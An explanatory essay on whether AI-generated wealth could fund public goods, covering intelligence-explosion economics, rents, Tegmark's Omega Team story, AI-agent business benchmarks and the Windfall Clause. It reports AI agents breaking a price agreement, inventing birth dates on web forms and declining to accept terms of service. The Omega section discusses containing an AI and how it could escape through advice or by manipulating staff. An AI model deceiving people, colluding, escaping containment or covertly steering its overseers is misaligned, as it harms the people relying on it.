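# Using AI-generated wealth to fund public goods: control, distribution and economic plausibility

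## How a lead in AI could become money for the public

Some writers on the future of AI expect one company, group or state to build a far more capable system before anyone else, grow very rich from it, and spend the money on science and human welfare. The idea appears in fiction and policy proposals. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have set aside shares for a similar purpose.

In the simplest scenario, a company builds an AI system that does most office and laboratory work better and more cheaply than people can, and its nearest rival needs another year to catch up. During that year the company sells the system's work, or uses the system to design drugs, software and machines that it then sells. It ends up with far more money than its owners could want for themselves. They pay for medical research, clean energy and poverty relief, and most people alive are better off for it.

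### Five steps from a lead to a gift

A good deal has to go right for this to happen. The scenario needs five things in turn:

1. A lead. Somebody has to be well ahead, for long enough to matter. This fails if several companies advance side by side, or if rivals copy each advance within weeks.
2. Profit from the lead. The better system has to bring in more money than it costs. Competition may push prices down to cost, the computing bill may swallow the income, or the system may excel at things few customers pay for.
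3. Control over the profit. The people who mean to give the money away must be the ones who decide where it goes. Investors or a government may overrule them, and they could lose control of the AI system itself.
4. Willingness to give. People who promised generosity when they had little may change their minds once they have a lot, or sell to someone who promised nothing.
5. Good use of the gift. A fund can have both the money and the will and still spend it on projects that do not work, or on buying influence.

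The more steps a chain has, the less likely the whole chain is to hold. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. If each had a 50% chance, it would hold one time in 32. Partial success is also possible, since a modest lead could still pay for a modest fund.

### Why some people expect one large lead

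A company with a new product normally gets a head start, and then rivals begin to catch up. The main reason to expect AI to be different is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

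Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop in modern terms. AI systems do the work of extra researchers and help build better AI systems, which can then do even more research. The paper focuses on software because a company can deploy an improved program almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

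Part of this is already happening. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People were still better at choosing goals. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design its own successor without human help. It said it had not reached that point and did not regard it as inevitable.

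Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends partly on how much each better model adds to its maker's research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the threshold at about 15% for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. On the paper's figures, 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is enough to raise the score by about one more point. If each point adds more than 15% to research effort, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. If it adds less, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

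Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, which would return roughly 0.6 of a point. This estimate is on the high side because it relies on Anthropic staff's own impression that AI had made them four times as productive. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so an estimate based on models from spring 2026 is weak evidence about 2027.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI systems did all the research. By the estimates they cite, the growing AI workforce would more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find, and the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. Several things might slow it, because experiments need scarce computing power, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however good the researchers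 are. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the field remains divided on whether such an intelligence explosion is possible.

The loop matters for wealth because it widens the gaps between companies. Suppose one company is three months behind another on the same path. If both take three steps every quarter, the gap stays at three steps. But if each company's pace doubles every quarter, the leader takes 3, 6, 12 and then 24 steps, and ends the year 24 steps ahead of a rival that is still only three months behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, concludes that a widening gap like this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in power.

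In this example, however, the rival reaches the same point three months later, so the leader has to use those months to gain something lasting, such as patents, factories, customers or a still longer lead. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the technology might spread quickly enough to limit any one actor's power. The acceleration could also be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than across the economy. In that case, a company could be far ahead in AI research but have little extra to sell.

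### Revenue, profit and the price of a share

Revenue is the money that customers pay a company. Profit is what remains after the company pays its costs, which for an AI developer are mostly chips, data centres, electricity and staff. A company with $10 billion of revenue and $12 billion of costs loses $2 billion and has no profit to distribute.

A company that is losing money may still have very valuable shares, because a share is a claim on future profits. Suppose a company will lose $1 billion a year for ten years, and then has an even chance of earning either $10 billion a year forever or nothing. Investors value future money less than money now, because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime, so they commonly discount it by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance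 to give away extreme profits, uses 10% as the approximate rate for internet software firms. At that rate, the future profits would be worth about $39 billion today if they were certain. An even chance of earning them is worth half that, and subtracting about $6 billion for the years of losses makes the company worth about $13 billion before it has made any profit. If bad news then cuts the odds of success to one in four, the value drops to about $3.5 billion, although nothing in the company's accounts has changed.

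AI companies depend heavily on expectations of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these companies pay for their research more with money from hopeful investors than with current revenue.

A charity given a tenth of the imaginary company would have $1.3 billion on paper, but it couldn't use that wealth to buy vaccines until it sold some shares, borrowed against them or received a dividend (a payment to shareholders), which loss-making companies seldom pay. Selling a large block quickly tends to push the price down, while selling slowly leaves the charity exposed to bad news about the company. Each sale also reduces any say the charity has in the company.

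### Rent, and how rivals wear it away

The scenario depends on what economists call rent, which is profit above what is needed to keep a business running. Rent usually exists because rivals cannot copy the business. Suppose a first mover's system does a task at a cost of $3, which covers computing, research and a normal return to investors, and customers will pay $10 because a person would charge $12. On a billion tasks a year, the rent is $7 billion, and the owners could give all of it away without harming the business.

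Then a second company builds a system nearly as good, and the two undercut each other until the price is $4. The rent shrinks to $1 billion, shared between them, and customers keep the other $6 billion. Penn State's *Rent-Seeking and Regulatory Capture* describes this as the normal course of a free market, where profits attract competitors who compete them away unless something keeps those competitors out. In AI, that barrier might be a secret method, a patent, a large stock of scarce chips, or a licence that the government grants to few companies.

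When a rent disappears, the public receives the benefit as lower prices, which may suit many people better than a gift from a company that overcharged them first. However, low prices do little for someone too poor to buy at $4, and nobody can direct the customers' $6 billion towards a malaria vaccine. *Mapping modern economic rents*, an article in the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, separates "good" rents, which are key to innovation and growth, from "bad" ones, which contribute to stagnation and inequality. A first mover's rent could be either. The prospect of earning it may be why anyone paid for the research, but the barrier that protects it may later keep out a better product.

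### Public goods and free riders

Cheap AI would not by itself pay for everything people want, because some of the most valuable things are hard to sell. If one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can, and the baker can refuse to hand it over without payment. By contrast, one person can use a public good without using it up, and it is hard to exclude others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* lists national defence, clean air and scientific ideas among its examples. Once a theory is public, any number of people can use it at once, and only something like a patent can keep them out.

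The encyclopedia entry illustrates the problem with two people, Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150 to build. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building, and each would gain 25 if they split the cost. But Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays the whole cost, he gains 100 for nothing, and if she doesn't pay, he would lose 50 by paying alone. Sally reasons the same way, so the station isn't built.

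This is the free-rider problem, and it gets worse as the number of beneficiaries grows, which for basic science is in the billions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the cost to the rest.

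A third person who wants Bob and Sally to have their station, and for whom 150 is a trivial sum, could simply pay for it. Nobody would have to persuade Bob or tax Sally. Much of the appeal of the AI scenario is that one extremely rich donor could buy things that benefit everyone but that almost no one would pay for alone.

The donor still has to know that the station is worth 200 rather than 20. When a government tries to charge people according to how much they value a public good, they understate its value in the hope that others will pay. When a donor pays, people are tempted to overstate its value because they get the good for free.

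Welfare spending often provides private goods, such as meals, hospital beds or cash payments, that go to one person and not another. The case for funding them rests on need or fairness and doesn't depend on the free-rider problem.

### Who directs the money

Control and willingness depend a great deal on who decides where the money will go, and on when they decide. In the simplest arrangement, whoever holds the wealth chooses what to give, to whom and when. This is quick and lets the owner respond to unforeseen needs, but it leaves everyone else with no claim if the owner gives nothing or attaches conditions.

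A commitment made in advance binds the owner before the money exists, when promising it costs less. A promise to give away $100 billion that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling due costs $1 billion on average, but once the fortune has arrived, the same promise costs the full $100 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues add that such a promise needs only the agreement of individual companies, whereas a new tax needs a political majority, and that the money can cross borders. They worry that companies will evade the promise through accounting tricks, loopholes or plain refusal. This risk grows with the sum owed, because a company rich enough to owe so much may also be strong enough to defy a court.

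Public ownership or taxation takes the decision away from the company's owners. A state can tax the profits, or hold shares and spend the returns on services or payments to citizens. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall than their own scheme. The weakness of taxation is that the profits may be concentrated in one or two countries, whose voters have little reason to share them with the rest of the world. If the first mover is a state, public ownership protects the public only to the extent that citizens can overrule their government.

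Five cases illustrate these arrangements, alone or in combination. In the physicist Max Tegmark's story of the Omega Team, published in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, a secretive group with the world's best AI decides everything. The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract under which AI companies would donate part of any profits so large that a firm could earn them only through an economically transformative advance in AI. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns and assign the excess to its nonprofit, and now has a foundation that owns shares in the company. Anthropic has a new fund that holds company shares, and its founders have made pledges about their own wealth. Advocates of public ownership want state investment funds to hold stakes in AI companies, or the companies to pay citizens a dividend.

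## The Omega Team: Tegmark's story of a company that earns, gives and takes power

Tegmark's story of the Omega Team opens his book *Life 3.0*, and Nautilus excerpted it in September 2017. It covers all five steps, from a lead in AI to gifts that benefit people, and ends with the team governing the world. Tegmark gives figures for many of the stages, so a reader can check how fast the money could grow and what would stop it.

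The Omega Team has almost finished an AI system called Prometheus, though other employees at the technology company where they work regard them as likeable dreamers, decades from their goal. The chief executive chose them for their idealism as well as their talent, and they believe that if they don't reach their goal first, someone less idealistic will. They have made Prometheus good above all at programming AI systems, because they accept Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. They start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. It is a slightly worse programmer than they are but vastly faster, and it redesigns itself repeatedly through the day. By nightfall they think it is ready to earn money.

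### The first week's money

The team begins with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay strangers small sums for short tasks, such as transcribing a recording or labelling a picture. Prometheus can do about half of the types of task acceptably well. For each type, it writes a small program that does only that task. The Omegas run many copies of these programs on computers they rent from Amazon, using thousands of accounts in the names of invented people. Every dollar they spend on computing brings in more than two dollars. Customers usually pay after about eight hours, and the team spends the money on more computing.

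Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold a day, or about 9% an hour. Tegmark remarks that an ordinary investor might be pleased with 9% a year. At the Omegas' rate, $1,000 would become $8,000 after one day, $512,000 after three and about $1 trillion after ten. Within 13 days it would exceed gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, but no website has enough work to sustain that growth.

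In the story, the Omegas reach the limit over the first weekend, when tasks run short and they find they cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. From then on, extra capital adds no profit, so their earnings stop compounding and become a flat daily sum. A dollar of computing earns a dollar of profit every eight hours, so a third of a million dollars, turned over three times a day, earns the full million. Tegmark doesn't give the starting stake, but $30,000 on Friday evening would reach that point by Sunday. A cleverer Prometheus could take on more kinds of task, but it could not make customers post more of them.

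So the team looks for a bigger market. It rejects the stock market because new rules on derivatives limit what it can do there and because selling its own products should earn far more. Computer games look ideal. The Omegas expect to spend $1 million on computing, finish a game in a day and sell $250 million worth in a week. Their money would double about eight times in eight days, growing about 3% an hour. By releasing several games a day, they think they could make $10 billion before the market was saturated.

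A security specialist on the team talks them out of it. A game needs full access to the player's computer, and nobody can fully check what a program written by Prometheus will do there. It might copy itself across the internet. For the same reason, the team stays out of the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

They settle on animated films and series because they are confident that a video cannot help Prometheus escape. Viewers get the first episode of each series free and pay 49 cents for each later episode. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month of the site's launch and more than $100 million a day after three months.

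Those figures imply much slower growth than the first weekend's. A tenfold rise in two months means revenue doubles about every 18 days, or grows by less than 0.2% an hour, although Prometheus is far more capable by then than it was on the Friday night. At 49 cents each, $100 million a day is about 200 million paid episodes, most of them 45 minutes long. Prometheus can take viewers from Netflix and Disney by making better films, but it can't increase the time people have to watch them.

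The size of each market is therefore the main limit on how fast the Omegas make money, though they are also slowed by their fear of being discovered or losing control of Prometheus. Prometheus's ability never limits them. If the scenario is realistic, a first mover's early fortune depends heavily on which markets it can enter and how openly it can trade in them. Even $100 million a day, which would make the Omegas one of the largest media companies in the world, comes to $36.5 billion a year, or roughly 0.03% of gross world product. To become richer than governments, they have to expand beyond media into the rest of the economy.

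### From films to patents

Prometheus designs better computer hardware and many other inventions, but the Omegas won't let it run robotic factories for fear that it would escape. So they hire scientists and engineers in several places and send them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending that the reports come from colleagues at the other sites. Research goes much faster because Prometheus has already worked out the answers, and the only delay is the time people need to understand each step and build the equipment. Within two years the team has the best computer hardware in the world and keeps it for Prometheus.

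The public sees a worldwide boom in new technology. A South Korean firm sells a battery that charges in under a minute, a Finnish firm sells a cheap solar panel twice as efficient as its best competitor, and a Californian company tests a drug against the most common cancers. The Omegas control all these firms through chains of intermediaries that their lawyers set up, and Prometheus supplies the firms with a stream of inventions to patent. The patents and the secrecy around Prometheus keep rivals out, so the firms earn large rents. Some make robots, which over the following years replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, shops, construction and farming.

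### What the gifts do

These companies start the giving by spending a significant fraction of their profits on hiring people for community projects, including many whose jobs the new technology has destroyed. Prometheus works out which jobs would most benefit the workers and the community at the least cost. In countries with good public services, the companies pay people to care for others or put on cultural events. In poorer places, they also pay to build and run schools, clinics, housing and parks. Local people almost everywhere agree that this work was long overdue.

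This philanthropy does a lot of good, but the Omegas also want power, and they use the same money to get it. Their companies donate generously to local politicians and make sure they get credit for the projects. The media business opens free news channels without advertisements and deliberately runs them at a loss. The channels pay good reporters well, expose real scandals and win more trust than their competitors, many of which give up and sell to buyers the Omegas secretly control. About two years after Prometheus launches, once people trust the channels, the Omegas begin to use them for persuasion. They also give away excellent online courses, some of which include video sequences designed to shift viewers' opinions gradually.

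Much of this persuasion is for causes that many readers would support, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, cutting the cost of renewable energy, and getting hostile countries to see each other more fairly. But support also grows for a political programme with seven slogans:

1. Democracy
2. Tax cuts
3. Cuts in government social services
4. Cuts in military spending
5. Free trade
6. Open borders
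7. Socially responsible companies

Tegmark explains that the programme is meant to erode every existing centre of power. The second to sixth slogans weaken states directly. Democracy helps the Omegas because they own the most persuasive media and can influence whom people elect. Socially responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide, or should have provided. The programme also reinforces itself. Tax cuts leave the state with less money, so its services get worse or disappear. The Omegas' companies provide better ones, and voters then see even less reason to pay taxes.

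Most voters tell pollsters that their lives are improving. Tegmark explains that the poorer half of the world's population had earned only about 4% of global income, so the companies could win these people's support and votes with a modest part of their profits (what it would cost to raise those incomes is a separate question). The losers include military contractors, the owners of older businesses, and ordinary people with pensions. Pension funds own older companies that are losing value, and the Omegas' companies mostly don't sell shares to the public.

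Later, the companies set up a charity called the Humanitarian Alliance to coordinate their projects. It works worldwide, including in countries that missed out on the technology boom, and Prometheus ranks the charity's plans by how much good they do per dollar. Support for a universal basic income, a regular tax-funded payment to everyone, collapses because the companies already seem to provide the same thing.

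Unlike the Alliance's support, a basic income is something citizens can claim by law from a government they can vote out. As well as giving people money, the Alliance involves them in working for its cause, and many come to feel more loyal to it than to their own governments. Its budget eventually dwarfs that of all governments combined, and it effectively becomes a world government. A few dictators refuse to be bought, and coups or popular uprisings remove them. Tegmark ends the story there, with one group in charge of the planet, and asks what its plan was.

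The Omegas may sincerely want what their charity appears to want, and most people are better off than before. All five steps have held, yet many people would still reject the outcome because nobody chose these rulers or can remove them. The Omegas gain this power because one hidden group owns the companies that put people out of work, the charity that rehires them and the news channels that report on both. If many independent donors or a public fund with published accounts had made the same gifts, the schools would have been just as good without anyone gaining that much power.

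### What the plot takes for granted

The plan depends on years of secrecy. The team needs invented account holders, shell companies, data centres whose stated purpose is false, and fake film suppliers in towns too remote for most journalists to visit. When people begin to suspect that a powerful AI is behind the films, the Omegas run a disinformation campaign. They hide the system because they expect that any powerful government that found out would shut them down or steal it. But the secrecy also means that nobody can hold them to a commitment to share their wealth, because nobody knows they have it.

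Tegmark also gives the team no equal rival. Other companies compete with its products, but none builds anything like Prometheus, even after its inventions have been on sale everywhere for several years. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that a single team is unlikely to get so far ahead of everyone else. If a second Prometheus had appeared in the third month, two film companies would have undercut each other's prices, and two sets of news channels would have pushed different slogans.

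The Omegas have no outside investors to satisfy either. With the money from Mechanical Turk, they don't need to ask their own company's finance chief for funding, and they justify keeping their later firms private by saying that shareholders would block spending on community projects. They are probably right about shareholders, but developing advanced AI is now so expensive that companies sell large stakes to investors long before they have profits to give away. Tegmark also overlooks the company that employs the Omegas. It paid for the computers and the research, so its owners would have a strong claim to the results.

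The assumption that the machine obeys may be the hardest to accept. The Omegas keep Prometheus on computers with no internet connection, and it can send messages and documents only to a machine they control. When they run its task programs elsewhere, they do so inside a sealed simulated computer. For transcription, the system takes in one audio file, returns one text, then erases its memory and restarts. These precautions are sensible against a program that tries to copy itself, but they do little to stop a system from deliberately giving bad advice. The Omegas follow Prometheus's plans for chips, factories, elections and charity, many of which they could not have devised and perhaps cannot judge. If it had aims of its own, it could pursue them through its advice without escaping. Later in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark retells the story with a Prometheus that escapes by manipulating a member of the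 team.

### What Tegmark wanted from the story

In a note at the end of the Nautilus excerpt, Tegmark asks readers whether anything remotely like the story could happen and whether they would want it to. He also asks what they want AI to do to jobs, laws and weapons in the coming decade. He does not present the story as a forecast or a recommendation. The story suits these questions because it is hard to object to any single gift, and a reader who dislikes the ending has to decide where the Omegas should have stopped.

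Tegmark has since argued against trying to win such a lead. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, he criticised the idea that democracies should race to a clear lead in AI and then share the benefits with countries that join them. He called this a suicide race, because nobody yet knows how to control a machine that surpasses people at everything, so both sides lose whoever builds it first. In the Omega story, he had assumed that the machine would obey. He would rather have powerful tools for particular purposes, such as curing diseases, that people can control. In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely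 and the public strongly supports it.

### Whether AI agents can earn money now

The start of the story is easier to test than the end. Several groups have measured whether AI agents can do paid work or run a business at a profit. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or an email account.

Simple tasks like those on Mechanical Turk are no longer a good test. Current AI models can transcribe a recording or label a picture, but so many companies offer such models that customers can go to one directly and pay very little, so most of the excess profit has gone. Work that customers still pay people to do is a more useful test.

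The Remote Labor Index, built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real freelance jobs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from experienced workers on the marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and was worth $632.60, although half were worth $200 or less. The agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer did. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it. The test leaves out jobs that involve physical work or talking to the client, so it probably overstates how well agents would do at freelance work in general.

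When the test came out in 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, the best score in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* was 15.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and could use more than 30 professional programs. Stronger models have come out since, so 15.8% probably understates what agents can do at the end of 2026.

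These figures allow a rough comparison with the Omegas. If Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, and those were of average value, each attempt would bring in about $100. The testers allowed it up to $150 of computing per project. If it used the whole allowance, each dollar of computing would earn 67 cents. To match the Omegas' two dollars, it would have to spend an average of $50 or less per project. The successes may be worth less than the average project, which would lower the return, but a sensible seller would take on only the kinds of work that the agent does well, as the Omegas did.

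That seller would also have to identify which work was good enough to send. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead of people, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated business that checked its own work this way would send clients a lot of work that human evaluators would reject.

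Demand for freelance services also shifts as people use more AI, and projects that involve AI have larger budgets, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork. Someone who automated last year's freelance jobs might find that clients now want different ones.

Running a business requires more than completing separate jobs, because mistakes build up. Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run businesses to see what goes wrong, tests this in *Vending-Bench 2*, where an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its spot. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. As of late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five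 runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

Turning $500 into $15,515 takes almost five doublings, or one every 74 days. The market partly limits this growth, as in Tegmark's story, because one vending machine can only sell so many drinks. But the agents are also well short of that limit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the same year, about four times the best AI result.

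On the leaderboard, Andon Labs estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best Western ones by about 111 days. In Tegmark's story, the Omegas take less time than that to get from their first online task to $100 million a day, so even a short lead over rivals could matter if progress became that fast. Progress is currently slower, and a 111-day lead is worth a few thousand dollars in the simulation.

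Rival agents may also try to protect their profits by agreeing on prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Results with real customers have been mixed. In 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office, with Andon Labs' staff restocking the shelves for an hourly fee. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year of running the office vending machine, the AI was doing so well that he doubted people could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and an office of AI researchers is an unusually friendly market.

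Running a proper shop has proved harder. Andon Labs opened one in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models, in charge of it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000, a lease at $7,500 a month, and instructions to make a profit. After about five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a little over $60,000 of the budget was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. Sales therefore roughly covered the AI, with little or nothing left for stock, staff or the lease, which comes to $37,500 over five months.

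Some of Luna's mistakes were simple. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and did nothing for months about an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, until Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy. Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in other tests, so Luna's leniency may explain some of the loss.

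The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, comes closest to the Omegas' first weekend. AI agents think up their own online businesses and try to make a profit with real money. In the run described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business, a bank account, a website and no human help. Each business had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 lost money.

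| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | 0 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | 41 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | 9 cents |

The last column is revenue divided by revenue plus losses. It excludes the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. Astra ranked first because it lost the least money, having attempted very little. Over the same 77 hours, the agents' $15,000 of starting capital fell to $12,258. If it had doubled every eight hours, it would have grown to nearly $12 million.

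Fable came closer to making a profit than the table suggests. It mainly sold funeral programmes and the energy reports that builders need for permits, and it found customers through Google advertisements. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on an advertisement bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. If Fable had matched that 4% without spending more, its revenue would have been about $1,640, still slightly below its costs of about $1,710. Andon Labs concluded that these models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. That seems fair, although 77 hours is a short time for any new business to find customers.

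In the test, Neon twice made up a date of birth when websites asked for one, while Faisal reports that Fable refused to enter a false one. Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business. The Omegas in Tegmark's story needed thousands of accounts in the names of people who didn't exist, and they might have had to fill in the forms themselves if they had used Fable or Astra.

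## The Windfall Clause: promising away extreme profits in advance

The Windfall Clause is meant for companies that, unlike the Omegas, work openly and can sign a contract about profits they do not yet expect. *Windfall Clause*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective philanthropy, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. O'Keefe and colleagues developed it in detail at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and published their full report in 2020. They write that the idea deserves more work, but that they are not very confident companies should adopt it.

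The company signs the contract with a distributor, a separate body that receives the money and spends it for the public. The amount depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of 1% of gross world product or more as a windfall. They chose a share over a fixed sum because AI might make the whole economy grow so fast that a profit that looks absurdly large today could become ordinary.

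### What a company would owe

The report's illustrative schedule works like income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its own bracket. With gross world product at roughly $120 trillion a year, about its present level, the brackets are:

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit in dollars | Share of that profit owed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
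| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion in a year, or 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the last $1.2 trillion. It owes about $251 billion in total, a little over 10% of its profit.

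The $251 billion would pay for an enormous amount of medical research. But O'Keefe and colleagues hope the clause could also support people whose work AI has made worthless. Divided among everyone alive, $251 billion is about $30 each. Even a company that made $12 trillion would owe about $2.2 trillion, or some $265 a person. These payments would be far too small to replace lost wages unless the money went to a small part of the world's population.

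Most companies would never owe anything. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06% of gross world product, which falls in the first bracket, and only the Saudi state oil company Aramco had reached the second. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third.

The 1% bracket raises little money, and its purpose is mostly legal and practical. A company that has paid small sums for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound, and the distributor gets some practice before the sums become large. The brackets also prevent jumps in the total owed, so an extra dollar of profit always leaves the company with more money, and it has no reason to hold its profit just below a threshold.

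Profit is an awkward trigger, though, because it can lag far behind the owners' wealth. If investors value a company at $3 trillion but it makes only $60 billion in profit this year, a founder with 5% of the shares has $150 billion, yet the company owes nothing under the clause. Anthropic would also owe nothing today, however highly investors valued its shares.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the company's market value as an alternative trigger. Managers would find it harder to lower this value without angering shareholders, but the company might owe money in a year when it made none. Another of their variants addresses this by letting the company pay in shares. Once its value or profit passed a set level, it would issue new shares to the distributor, and existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

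### Why a company might sign

The clause appeals to companies mainly because the cost is remote and the goodwill starts at once. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain favour with customers and governments, and to more easily hire researchers who want to work somewhere responsible. One study they cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one, though such companies may differ in other ways. A foreign government might also hesitate to seize a company that had promised to share its profits with that country's people.

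In the report's example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. The report estimates that the promise costs the company about $650 million in 2019, after discounting by 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance that it owes nothing. For comparison, the drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year.

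This estimate depends heavily on the odds and date of a windfall. If a company today had a 10% chance of owing $251 billion a year from 2036, the same method would put the cost at nearly $90 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, since a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign. They also point out that willingness to sign should indicate poor prospects. The promise costs least for companies that expect never to pay, so a long list of signatories might still leave out the company that eventually earns the windfall.

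No major AI company committed to a windfall clause while the promise was cheap to make. AABoyles (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*. The question closed in January 2025 with the answer no, and by then forecasters had put the chance at 1%. No company appears to have announced that it has signed one since.

The clause may also lack signatories because hardly anyone pressed companies to sign it. In the report's own historical example, a government refused money it was offered. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

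### Whether directors may promise so much

Directors of a US company must act in its interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where more large US companies are incorporated than in any other state.

Delaware companies may give to charity, and judges generally defer to directors who think a gift will benefit the business, for example through goodwill. The gift must also be reasonable in size, and judges use the limit on tax-deductible corporate donations as a guide. That limit was 10% of taxable income when the report came out. In the one Delaware case on this point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, one side valued a gift to a museum at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right.

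A company in the third bracket could easily owe more than 10%. The report answers that judges should assess the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. It compares the clause to share options. Investors valued Facebook at about $100 million in 2005. Later that year, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a company that size, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them.

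Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to bring a case, and later payments would not restart that period. Judges are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, which here would be the distributor.

This argument seems good for a small company in 2020 with a remote chance of a windfall, but it is weaker for a leading AI company now. If directors think a windfall is likely, the promise would have a large expected cost, and they would need to show a correspondingly large benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent.

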